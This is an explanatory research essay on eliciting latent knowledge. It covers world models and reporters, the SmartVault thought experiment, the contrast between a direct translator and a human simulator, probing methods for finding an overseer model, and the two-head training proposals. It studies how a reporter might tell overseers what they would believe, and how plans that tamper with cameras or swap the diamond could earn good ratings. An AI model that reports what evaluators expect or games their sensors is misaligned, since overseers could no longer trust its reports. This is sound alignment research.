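# World models that contain a model of their human overseers

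## World models, reporters and the labels that train them

A world model is a machine-learning model that predicts future observations, usually from past observations and an action. Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars use world models to try out a manoeuvre before the machine makes it. The model in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) takes past camera images, the car's past positions and the position it would move to next, and outputs a probability distribution over the next image. If engineers feed each predicted image back in, the model produces a video of what the camera would show if the car braked or pulled out. A language model similarly predicts the next fragment of text from the fragments before it.

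A world model that takes in and predicts images holds its estimate of the situation in internal numbers called the latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a common design, in which an encoder turns the current camera images into a latent state and a transition model computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. In the paper's simulations, the latent state was a list of 544 numbers; for a real robot arm, it was 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches. Training keeps whatever helps to predict the next observation, and no engineer decides what any single number stands for.

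Driving models build a good deal into their latent states. *WALT* (2026), a paper on planning a car's path, lists scene layout, object motion and temporal context among the contents. AgentWorld, the system in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), has a more orderly latent state, with an entry for each road user that covers its type, 3D geometry, motion and interactions with other road users.

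A person can watch the predicted clip to judge whether a manoeuvre is safe, but the clip shows only what the camera would show, and harm can happen outside the frame or behind an obstacle. If the latent state already represents that harm, it would be useful to read it out directly. Engineers train a component called a reporter to do this. It takes the latent state as input and answers a question about the situation, such as whether anyone gets hurt. It learns from examples for which people called labelers have supplied the answers, or labels. Labelers are overseers, a broader term for anyone whose judgment trains or checks the system.

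Simple reporters of this kind already run on robots. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 sequences of arm movements, 150 of which ended in a spill, and trained a world model on them. They then labeled the failures in the images by hand and used those labels to train a small network that sorts latent states into failures and non-failures. Using the world model's predictions, they also calculated which states made a spill unavoidable, so that a safety controller could take over before any candy left the bag. They tested the controller on a program that had learned a careless way of lifting the bag. Over 15 runs with the controller and 15 without, it cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%.

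The hand labels marked what the paper calls "apparent failures". A later paper on the same kind of filter, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), describes its labels as "indicating visible safety hazards". The difference between visible and actual failures hardly matters for spilled candy, because the table is in view. In one of their simulated tasks, where a car steers round an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues took the labels from the simulator's true state, which has no equivalent outside a simulator, so those labels could not differ from the actual failures.

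Sometimes a reporter fails because the fact never reached the latent state. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. The labels were good because they came from an infrared camera, but a safety filter on a world model that had seen only ordinary colour images still failed to prevent burns in 17 of 20 trials. A filter on a world model with infrared input succeeded every time. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, give the general rule that if the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, anything that reads only that state must treat them alike. A second encoder, trained on the safety labels, can recover information that the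 first one dropped from the images, but not information that the images never contained.

### The SmartVault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report correctly a fact that its latent state holds but its overseers cannot see for themselves. The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, a world model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the action sequence with the best predicted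 rating.

Many of these sequences are too intricate for anyone to follow, so people can rate them only by how things look at the end. A plan that leaves the diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The search makes this worse than an ordinary blind spot because it examines many plans and keeps whichever looks best, for whatever reason. Christiano and colleagues agree that more cameras are a good idea, but worry that a sufficiently sophisticated plan would get round any given set of them. They also dislike having to install ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

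They propose getting the answer from the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts the footage that a doctored camera will produce, they argue, its computation must somewhere reflect the doctoring. This inference is safest when the forecast would have been different without the tampering. A predictor that has only learned that footage of a diamond tends to be followed by more footage of a diamond could get the same frames right without representing the fake. Their informal criteria for what a model "knows" address this by requiring that some feature of the computation vary with the fact and that the model predict better as a result. They also limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

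The reporter is a second output head added to the predictor to extract the answer. The predictor first infers what is happening, then generates video from that inference, and the reporter uses the same inference to answer questions in words. People train it by watching footage and answering questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They label only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious, so that the labels are correct. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the AI's plans become too clever for the labelers to follow.

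### Two reporters with the same training loss

This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator answers with what the world model represents as true. A human simulator answers with what a human judge would believe after seeing the predicted observations.

Christiano and colleagues make the difference exact by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies it. The person has one coarse variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the predictor's variables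 for the footage and the actions, and applies the person's own way of reasoning to them to work out what the person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 report that real networks and real people are messier than this. But they want a training method that works whatever form the predictor takes, so failure in this simple case is enough to rule a method out. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

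Write z for the latent state behind a predicted clip and y for the label that a person gave the clip. Training looks for a reporter r that makes the average loss small:

L(r) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(r(zᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the N labeled clips, and ℓ is the penalty for an answer that differs from the label. D is the direct translator and H is the human simulator. Both are functions of z, since the world model computes the predicted clip from z. On every labeled clip, H(zᵢ) = yᵢ because the label is what the person believed on seeing the clip. If the person and the world model were both right on every labeled clip, then D(zᵢ) = yᵢ as well, so the two reporters have the same loss and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

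The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers on clips where the person would be wrong. If such a clip is missing from the training set, it adds nothing to either reporter's loss. If it is included with a wrong label, it raises the direct translator's loss. The direct translator's loss also rises when the world model is mistaken about a clip that a person labelled correctly.

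*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It uses the term "evaluation simulator" because the grader that scores the answers might be a program rather than a person. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations that training does not cover, a training method that is indifferent among all the models that do well in training may produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome, and it depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to lower the loss, reaches some solutions more easily than others, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which of the two reporters it would find.

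The two reporters can differ even when the person has all the data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human, who has all the drone's data but cannot interpret it. The problem also extends beyond cameras and sensors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same pair of terms for language models whose outputs suit whatever an evaluator can currently check.

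Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person plan the tampering and then supply the label, since the planner knows things an onlooker would miss. A reporter that answers as the onlooker would gets those cases wrong. A reporter that makes the best inference a person could make gets them right, but it would still fail on a plan that exploits physics no person understands.

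Other proposals reward reporters whose answers vary with the latent state, on the assumption that a human simulator ignores most of it. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of submitted proposals, gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the latent state as a random seed to pick one of the possible situations that fit the observations. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Friedl and colleagues, writing five years later, do not offer one.

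### A cyclist behind a truck

The same problem comes up without a thief or tampering. Suppose a driving world model predicts short clips of what a car's front camera will show, and annotators watch the clips and mark whether anyone is hurt. In one clip, a cyclist passes behind a truck, and another car hits the cyclist there, out of the camera's sight. The clip ends before anything comes out from behind the truck.

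Suppose the latent state tracks the cyclist throughout. This is plausible if the model has an entry for each road user, as in AgentWorld, because the cyclist was in view a moment earlier and a model that lost track of people whenever something blocked the view would predict badly when they reappeared. The latent state then contains the cyclist's path, the other car's path and the collision, but the annotator sees a truck and marks the clip "no one hurt".

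| Predicted clip | Annotator | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist rides on unharmed, in full view | No one hurt | No one hurt | No one hurt |
| A car hits the cyclist in full view | Someone hurt | Someone hurt | Someone hurt |
| A car hits the cyclist behind the truck | No one hurt | Someone hurt | No one hurt |

A reporter trained on clips like the first two could be either one, and testing it on more clips like those would not show which. A planner that relies on the human simulator would classify a manoeuvre as safe even if it led to the third clip. If the cyclist had never come into view and the latent state contained no information about a collision, both reporters would answer "no one hurt", and a better method of training the reporter would not help.

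To match the annotator's answer on the third clip, the human simulator has to predict what people notice in a few seconds of video, what they assume about the space behind a truck, and how sure they want to be before they mark an injury. Driving world models have had little opportunity to learn this. According to *Driver-WM* (2026), existing ones mostly model the scene outside the car and leave out even the driver, and the annotator isn't at the scene at all, only watching the finished clip. Language models have more opportunity, because they learn from text in which people often describe and judge what they have seen. Which world models already contain what is needed to predict an annotator's answer? If the human simulator can reuse that knowledge instead of learning it from the labels, how much less likely is training to produce the direct translator?

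## What it takes to contain a model of an overseer

An overseer model is the part of a world model, if it has one, that lets someone predict an overseer's judgments. To test for one, a researcher has to specify whose judgments to predict, on what question, and from what evidence. For the driving clips, the test is whether the world model can be used to predict the annotators' judgments about whether anyone is hurt, based on the predicted clip. The same world model might be more useful for predicting what a traffic police officer would conclude from the clip than what a child would.

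The definition must also limit the amount of learning allowed, because with enough labeled clips, a large enough network could learn to imitate the annotators from scratch, using the world model only to produce the pictures. A fair test compares the world model with another that represents the street just as well but contains nothing about how people judge. If predicting the labels takes less learning from the first world model than from the second, the first contains an overseer model, and the size of the difference measures how much of an overseer model it contains.

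### From a clip to a label

Before the 2021 report on the SmartVault, Christiano wrote an idealised person's answer as a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is the clip, and s is a full sequence of events, covering every object and how it moves. O(s) is the clip the person would expect to see if s happened. P is what the person believes before watching, including which situations are common and how things tend to move. P(s | O(s) = ω) is what the person believes after ruling out every sequence that would have produced a different clip. Answer then turns those beliefs into words. For example, Christiano's imaginary person, if asked whether there is a cat in the room, might reply that there was one until recently but it has probably just left.

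Suppose that in 10,000 streets like the one in the truck clip, the annotator would expect the cyclist to ride on safely in 9,980, to stop behind the truck in 15, and to collide with a car in 5. All three outcomes produce the same footage, so after watching the clip she still estimates the chance of an injury at 5 in 10,000, and she marks "no one hurt". The world model, which has tracked the other car, might assign a 97% probability to the collision. If her instructions told her to flag any chance of injury above 1 in 10,000, she would flag the clip, even though she saw and believed the same things. Her label therefore depends on how she turns a belief into one of the permitted answers, as well as on what she sees and infers.

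Christiano's formula describes an ideal reasoner, and he acknowledges that real people make errors and have cognitive limits. Errors can enter at every step. An annotator who is looking at the left of the screen misses a fall on the right, so her beliefs rest on less than the whole clip. If she takes a wide-angle lens for an ordinary one, she misjudges the distance between two cars, which is an error in O. If she underrates how often people get hurt at low speed, the error is in P. She might also understand "hurt" to exclude a grazed knee. Writing J for a particular group of labelers, a fuller version is:

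label = Answer_J(q, P_J(s | what J noticed in ω)), apart from random slips

No reporter can predict when an overseer will make a slip such as hitting the wrong key. The overseer's other errors recur, so a model of the overseer that includes them predicts the labels better than one that assumes an ideal reasoner.

### Five ways to represent people

A driving model has to represent people somehow, because people move in front of the car, but that alone does not give it an overseer model. The table uses the clip of the cyclist and the truck to distinguish five things that a world model might represent.

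| What the world model represents | In the truck clip | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bodies | A cyclist-shaped object passes behind a truck at 5 metres a second | Where the object will reappear |
| Agents with goals and beliefs | The cyclist wants to reach the junction and has not seen the other car | Whether the cyclist will brake |
| A typical viewer | Most people shown the clip would assume that the cyclist rode on | What people in general would say about the clip |
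| These labelers | The annotators get four seconds per clip on a small screen, with instructions to mark only clear injuries | The label |
| The source of the training signal | The annotators' answers train the system itself | How giving a certain answer would change the system |

A human simulator has to output the annotator's label, so it needs a model of someone watching the clip. A model of moving bodies isn't enough, because the label depends on what a viewer makes of the motion. A model of the cyclist's goals and beliefs isn't enough either, because the cyclist has beliefs about a road and the annotator has beliefs about a clip. If the world model represents a typical viewer, the reporter only has to learn from the labels how the annotators differ from one, for example because of a rule against marking injuries that nobody can see. If the world model represents these particular annotators,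 the reporter only has to learn where in the latent state to find that representation.

The reporter can do all this without representing training. If it answers "no one hurt" for the truck clip, it gets the same loss whether or not the system represents that annotators' answers determine that loss. For instance, the human simulator in the Bayes-net example from Christiano and colleagues has no variable for the labeling process.

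The closest case to an exception is a labeling process in which annotators see the reporter's draft answer first and tend to agree with it. The label then depends partly on the reporter's own output, so the reporter has to model how people respond to suggestions, but it still doesn't have to model what happens to the label afterwards. A system that represents the grading of its answers might answer differently when it predicts that an answer will be graded, which is a separate problem from copying what the labelers believe.

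### A pedestrian, an absent labeler and a bystander

A pedestrian at the kerb watches the car and decides whether it will stop. A world model that predicts whether she steps out may represent what she can see, what she expects the car to do and what she wants. That is a model of a person judging the vehicle that the system is planning for, and it has most of the structure of Christiano's formula, with a step off the kerb in place of a spoken answer. She isn't an overseer, because her judgment neither trains nor checks the system. Some of the model could carry over to the annotators, who probably have similar expectations about how cars behave, but her viewpoint and her question would not.

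A world model might also manage with much less than this. It may have learned only that people whose heads point towards the car tend to wait. The two possibilities lead to different predictions when a parked van blocks the pedestrian's view of the car. A world model that represents only bodies will still treat her turned head as a sign that she will wait, while one that represents what she can see will allow for her stepping out.

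A world model might contain a model of its annotators even if no road camera ever films them. Someone who had read thousands of descriptions of accident videos could guess quite well how a stranger would answer a question about one, and a world model trained on such descriptions might predict the answer too. Footage of an annotator cycling to work would show how she looks and moves, but nothing about her judgments.

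A world model can also have this knowledge without using it on a given input. The latent state for the truck clip describes a street, and predicting the street doesn't require working out what someone in an office would think of the footage. The network's weights might still let it work that out when the input mentions a person watching the clip. A researcher who looked only at latent states for streets would miss this, so she should also have the world model predict what a viewer would write about the clip, if it can take such an input, and examine the latent state while it does.

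Suppose a bystander on the pavement beyond the truck sees the collision. Friedl and colleagues call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise, so the collision is observable for the bystander and latent for the annotator. The paper's example is Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846.

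If the world model represents the bystander's beliefs, perhaps because they explain why she starts running, then its latent state contains "a person believes that someone is hurt". A reporter that read out her belief would give the right answer on the truck clip, as the direct translator would, but the wrong answer when she mistook a film stunt for an accident. It would not be a human simulator either, because it would report her belief and not the camera viewer's. To tell the three reporters apart, a researcher needs a set of clips that distinguishes the facts from each person's belief, and the two beliefs from each other. For a yes-or-no question this takes more than one clip, because three yes-or-no answers can't all differ at once.

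### What a probe can establish

Researchers look for such representations with probes. They freeze the trained model, run it on many inputs and record its internal activations. Then they train a small classifier to predict some property from those activations and test it on new inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and notes that researchers have variously taken good results as evidence that a representation is high quality, that the information can be read from it, or that the model uses the information.

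High probing accuracy alone establishes very little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT, a language model that converts each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, holds exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The proof assumes only that different sentences get different numbers. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and if BERT's numbers identify the sentence, no information is lost.

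A similar argument applies to world models and annotators. An annotator's label depends on the clip and on chance, and the world model computes the clip from the latent state, so the latent state determines everything about the label that anyone could predict from the clip. In this sense, every world model that can produce the clip "contains" the label, even if its training data had nothing to do with how people judge.

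World models differ in how much work it takes to extract information about an overseer from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the standard example of encrypted messages, which carry a great deal of information about an opponent's plans in the mathematical sense, though an eavesdropper with limited computing power can't use it. The paper defines usable information relative to a set of permitted predictors, as the amount by which seeing the data reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor in that set. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can't create information in the mathematical sense, but can increase usable information by turning existing information into a form that is easier to learn from. A world model that contains a model of an overseer has already done part of the annotator's reasoning.

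### Control tasks and code length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of a result comes from the probe. In their main task, a probe identified each word's part of speech from the internal numbers of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave every distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks.

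A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network did marginally better on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and takes a high value to mean that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong, because random tags don't completely isolate the probe's contribution. ELMo's representations also identify the word, which is all that predicting random tags requires, and some probes use that information better than others. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind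 of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it's less clear how to build one for a whole sentence. The same difficulty arises for a whole clip, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that can be adapted. It probes a language model's internal states at successive points in a chain of reasoning, where a state's position alone partly predicts the outcome. For the control, all states at the same position get the same random label, so the control score measures how well a probe can score by recognising position. With driving clips, all clips from the same street could get the same random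 label.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. They imagine that Alice has the latent states and the labels, that Bob has only the latent states, and that Alice wants to send him the labels as cheaply as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends a first block of labels without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. The total length is:

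L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | zⱼ)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sum runs over all later labels, and p is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label yⱼ after reading the latent state zⱼ. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a shorter code than one that needs thousands, even if both end up equally accurate.

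On the lowest layer of ELMo, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), even though the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Voita and Titov tested ten versions of the probe and found that accuracy on this layer was misleading for eight of them, while code length was misleading for none.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher renders 400 driving-simulator clips, each showing a collision that injures someone in plain view of the camera. Annotators get four seconds per clip and notice the injury in only 200. A probe that reads only whether someone is hurt would match half of the annotators' labels, and so would a probe that reads only whether anything blocks the camera's view, because both give the same answer for every clip. To do better, a probe needs some information about what people notice.

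She trains the same kind of probe on two world models, one that learned from driving footage alone and one that learned from the same footage plus viewers' written descriptions. Both probes match the annotators on 89% of new clips. For the control task, she assigns a random label to each of the simulator's 40 streets, and both probes get 87% of these labels right. The two probes therefore have the same accuracy and selectivity.

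She then computes the code lengths. Without any probe, 400 yes-or-no labels cost 400 bits.

| Labels to send | First 50 clips | Next 50 | Next 100 | Last 200 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels, footage and descriptions | 50 | 35 | 55 | 100 | 240 |
| Annotators' labels, footage only | 50 | 50 | 95 | 150 | 345 |
| Random label for each street, either model | 50 | 50 | 90 | 150 | 340 |

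The model with descriptions needs 105 fewer bits than the footage-only model, and that difference is this probe's measure of the overseer model. With the footage-only model, the annotators' judgments are no easier to learn than arbitrary labels for streets. Voita and Titov also suggest a way to separate how hard the probe is to learn from how well it fits. Suppose a probe trained on all 400 clips could encode the labels at 0.5 bits each, or 200 bits in total, with either model. The rest of the code, 40 bits for the model with descriptions and 145 for the other, is used to learn the probe.

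These totals depend on the kind of probe, and the gap might shrink or grow with another kind. They also don't show whether the world model represents a typical viewer or these labelers in particular. To find out, the researcher could show the same clips to people who have 20 seconds for each. These people would notice more collisions, so the labels would change, but a latent state computed from the clip alone would stay the same. Any difference between the groups has to come from the probe, unless the world model takes the labeling conditions as an input.

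### Information that the world model uses

A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use in its own predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still be trained to detect it. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's internal numbers, and found that removing a property that probes detected easily did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions.

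To find out what information a model uses, researchers change that information and observe the downstream effects, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work for the standard that an intervention should remove all of the targeted property and leave unrelated information alone. Probes can overstate what a model uses, but they can also miss it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Swapping some internal states between images changed the models' counts, although probes recovered little about the count from those states.

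*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studies how a language model represents a fact about a person that it has to infer, in this case their level of expertise. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe could read the partner's expertise best at layer 8 of the model's 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. By layer 40, its accuracy was close to chance.

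They then took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference in the model's internal numbers at a chosen layer. On a scale where 1 means that the whole difference reached the last layer, the effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. So the model represents the partner's expertise in its early layers, well before the layers where that information can affect what it writes. The evidence comes from one model and a small set of conversations that a version of the same model wrote, so the probe may partly be detecting the model's habits in writing each character.

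Whether the world model uses its overseer model has little effect on how much computation a human simulator needs, because the reporter can read information that the rest of the network ignores. Use has more effect on whether the information lasts, since training tends to preserve what improves predictions and may overwrite the rest. The computation needed also depends on which layer the reporter reads. In Llama-3.3-70B, a simple reporter that read layer 8 would get a fair estimate of the partner's expertise with almost no extra computation, but one that read layer 40 would get almost nothing.

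## Why an existing overseer model makes the human simulator cheap

In 2021, Christiano gave a reason to expect training to produce the human simulator even when every label is correct. A world model that predicts people well already contains most of what a human simulator needs, so the reporter can reuse it. A direct translator has to learn how to put the contents of the latent state into words, which may take much more learning. The argument has four premises:

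1. The world model already predicts people, because what people do affects what happens next.
2. Predicting people includes predicting what they say, so the world model already contains a good deal about how people use words.
3. A human simulator only has to point to this knowledge, which takes few bits. A direct translator has to specify what words mean a second time, which takes many.
4. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, learning favours the one that adds fewer bits to the world model.

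Christiano's example is a system that receives a few days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People who have watched the later footage supply the training answers. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice, a direct translator would report the blackmail when asked. A human simulator would report it only if the people answering would have found out. The human simulator needs only one item from the predicted world, the answer that a person will enter into the training set. The direct translator needs rules for recognising trains and homes in the latent state, and similar rules for every other word a question might contain.

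Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, writes the two reporters as programs that differ only in their last line. Both start from the world model's description of the situation and deduce its consequences. The direct translator converts the question into the world model's terms, finds the answer among the deductions and converts it back into words. The human simulator searches the deductions for a statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q". It can match the question as a string of characters without understanding what it means.

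### Ten thousand bits against one thousand

Christiano illustrated the argument with example figures. The world model takes N bits to specify, where N is a trillion. An output head adds 10,000 bits if it answers honestly and 1,000 bits if it predicts human answers.

A simplicity prior halves a solution's probability for every extra bit in its description, so the ratio between the two systems is:

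P(N + 1,000 bits) / P(N + 10,000 bits) = 2^9,000

That number has 2,710 digits, although the 9,000 bits are less than a hundred-millionth of the whole system. The argument would hold with a much smaller gap, since thirty bits would already favour the human simulator by about a billion to one. More clips on which the two reporters agree would not change the ratio.

### Specifying language once

Christiano's proposed fix starts from the observation that a system with a direct translator describes language twice, once in its model of the people who use language and once in the translator. If the translator came first, much of the model of people would follow from it.

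For example, suppose the annotators' use of words depended on only ten yes-or-no conventions, such as whether a grazed knee counts as "hurt". A world model that predicts what they say has to specify all ten, which takes 10 bits. A human simulator adds perhaps 1 bit to point to the annotators, for a total of 11. A direct translator adds the ten conventions again, for a total of 20.

We can instead specify the translator first, which takes 10 bits, and then a simulator head, which takes 1. We then draw the annotators' conventions at random until the two heads give the same answers on the training clips. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of conventions makes them agree, so this determines all ten conventions without any further bits. The total is again 11 bits, but the system now contains a direct translator.

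Christiano's proposal does the same thing with his larger figures:

| Step | Bits added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Specify half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions | N/2 | N/2 |
| Specify both heads, the translator at 10,000 bits and the simulator at 1,000 | 11,000 | N/2 + 11,000 |
| Draw the other half of the world model, including the model of people | N/2 | N + 11,000 |
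| Redraw that half until the two heads agree on the training questions | −10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The last step saves 10,000 bits if only one in 2^10,000 randomly drawn models of people uses words correctly. *Understanding the two head strategy for teaching ML* (2022), a plainer account of the method, gives the general formula:

p_G(a, b) = p(a, b) / p(G | a)

Here a is everything specified before the redrawing, b is the part drawn afterwards, and G is the condition that the heads agree. For the system with one translator head and one simulator head, p(a, b) is 2^−(N + 11,000) and p(G | a) is 2^−10,000, and dividing the first by the second gives 2^−(N + 1,000). The rival system, whose two heads both simulate the human, takes N + 1,000 bits to specify, because a second copy of the same head adds almost none. Its heads agree whatever the model of people looks like, so p(G | a) is 1, and its result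 is also 2^−(N + 1,000).

A simplicity prior alone is not a practical way to use this compressed description, because the resulting program would have to repeat an enormous search whenever it answered a question. It would store the heads and half of the world model, then reconstruct the rest by searching for a version in which the heads agree. Christiano's proposal moves the search into training. In practice he would replace the redrawing with gradient descent, alternating between updates to the two groups of weights. Engineers train generative adversarial networks in much the same way, with two networks that improve by competing with each other.

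The saving depends on strong assumptions. The training answers must be correct and varied enough to pin down how people use words in general. A random model of a person must also be no more likely to use words correctly than a random translator. Christiano gives a deliberately silly counterexample, a world model that simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language take over the world. Randomly drawn worlds might then produce correct language use far more often than randomly drawn translators would. If one model of people in 2^4,000 passed the check, the saving would be 4,000 bits and the total would be N + 7,000, much worse than the human simulator's.

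### Breaking the tie

Even if everything works, the repair only removes the human simulator's advantage, since at best the system recovers the bits it used on the translator. Christiano did not believe the repair could create a preference for the direct translator, because training could always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other.

To break the tie, he proposed two labeling processes. In the simple one, a person answers the question. In the complex one, people also use recordings, other people's answers and help from machine-learning systems. The two heads have to agree on a small dataset that the simple process labels correctly. The head that gives the final answers also has to fit a larger dataset, which includes cases where the complex process catches the simple one's mistakes.

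A head that predicts the simple process now fails on the larger dataset. A head that predicts the complex process fits it, but Christiano supposes that this head takes 2,000 bits, so a system with two such heads takes N + 2,000. The direct translator paired with a simulator of the simple process still takes N + 1,000, which is 1,000 bits fewer. Another option pairs a predictor of the complex process with a predictor of the simple one. Its heads take at least 2,000 bits, and it takes more bits than the direct translator's system only if the agreement between its heads saves fewer than 1,000. Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic". Any mistake that the complex process fails to catch would still count against the direct translator.

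### Other ways to use the check

Hubinger found that the redrawing step can also help the wrong reporter. The method lets a system impose a condition on its world model and recover the bits that the condition determines. Christiano intended the condition to be agreement between a translator and a simulator, but the system could use a different one.

Suppose a system with only a human simulator requires its world model to be logically consistent, and that this check takes 500 bits to specify and settles 100,000 bits of the world model. The system's total falls to N − 98,500. A system with a translator could add the same check, but a consistent world model might already contain much of what agreement between the heads would have settled. If consistency had settled 4,000 of the 10,000 bits of language, agreement would recover only the other 6,000. The total would then be N − 94,500, which is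 4,000 bits more than with only the human simulator. These figures are hypothetical. Hubinger calls the overlap between the two savings the composition problem.

A more damaging condition would require the world model to predict one part of each training video from the rest. Few random world models could do this, and those that could would probably have to represent people and their language well. The condition would therefore determine most of the trillion bits, and the direct translator would recover almost no additional bits in return for its 10,000.

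Hubinger tried to block this by requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer contained information about the training data. But people can't answer every question correctly, and a direct translator should disagree with them when they are wrong. The system therefore needs a rule for when agreement is required, such as "only if the person should understand the question". If the rule depends on the system's model of the person, a model of someone who understands nothing passes automatically, because the rule never requires agreement. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem. Training wouldn't select such a model, because it would be useless for predicting the training answers. But it takes few bits to describe, so a random draw would produce one fairly often. Passing the check would then no longer be rare and would save almost no bits.

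Another shortcut would be a slightly wrong model of people that makes the world easier to predict. If the people in the model never chose to live for a million years, the system wouldn't have to work out what they would say at that age. Christiano had a similar worry and proposed holding the translator fixed while training adjusted the other weights for agreement. Hubinger estimated that a version of this proposal would make the shortcut about twice as demanding, which might not be enough.

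Arranging for the model of people to fall in the half that the system draws second also carries a penalty. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but thought the problem might disappear in a network that could grow as needed, with a fixed penalty for each added part. He considered the other difficulties serious enough that neither version of the method would work as it stood. These objections apply only to the repair, though the original argument could still fail for other reasons.

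### Can the direct translator reuse the same knowledge?

The premise that the direct translator must specify language again is probably the weakest of the four. Suppose a car hits a cyclist in full view. To predict the annotator's answer, the world model has to represent that she sees the collision, concludes that someone is hurt and marks the clip accordingly. The link from her conclusion to her mark is the knowledge of language that a translator needs. If the reporter could feed the world model's representation of what happened into that link in place of her conclusion, it would answer correctly about the truck clip without specifying language again.

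Hubinger thought a translator could "very plausibly" make up for all of its extra complexity in this way, and described two situations in which it could not. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, and so predict the annotator's answer without any identifiable step where an idea turns into words. Or it might represent her reasoning at a convenient level but with her mistakes built in. If she habitually treats low-speed collisions as harmless, the simplest way to copy her use of "hurt" is to copy that habit too, and the translator would then behave like the simulator. Hubinger assumed for the rest of the analysis that translation was more complex, so the problems with the two-headed method don't help settle whether it is.

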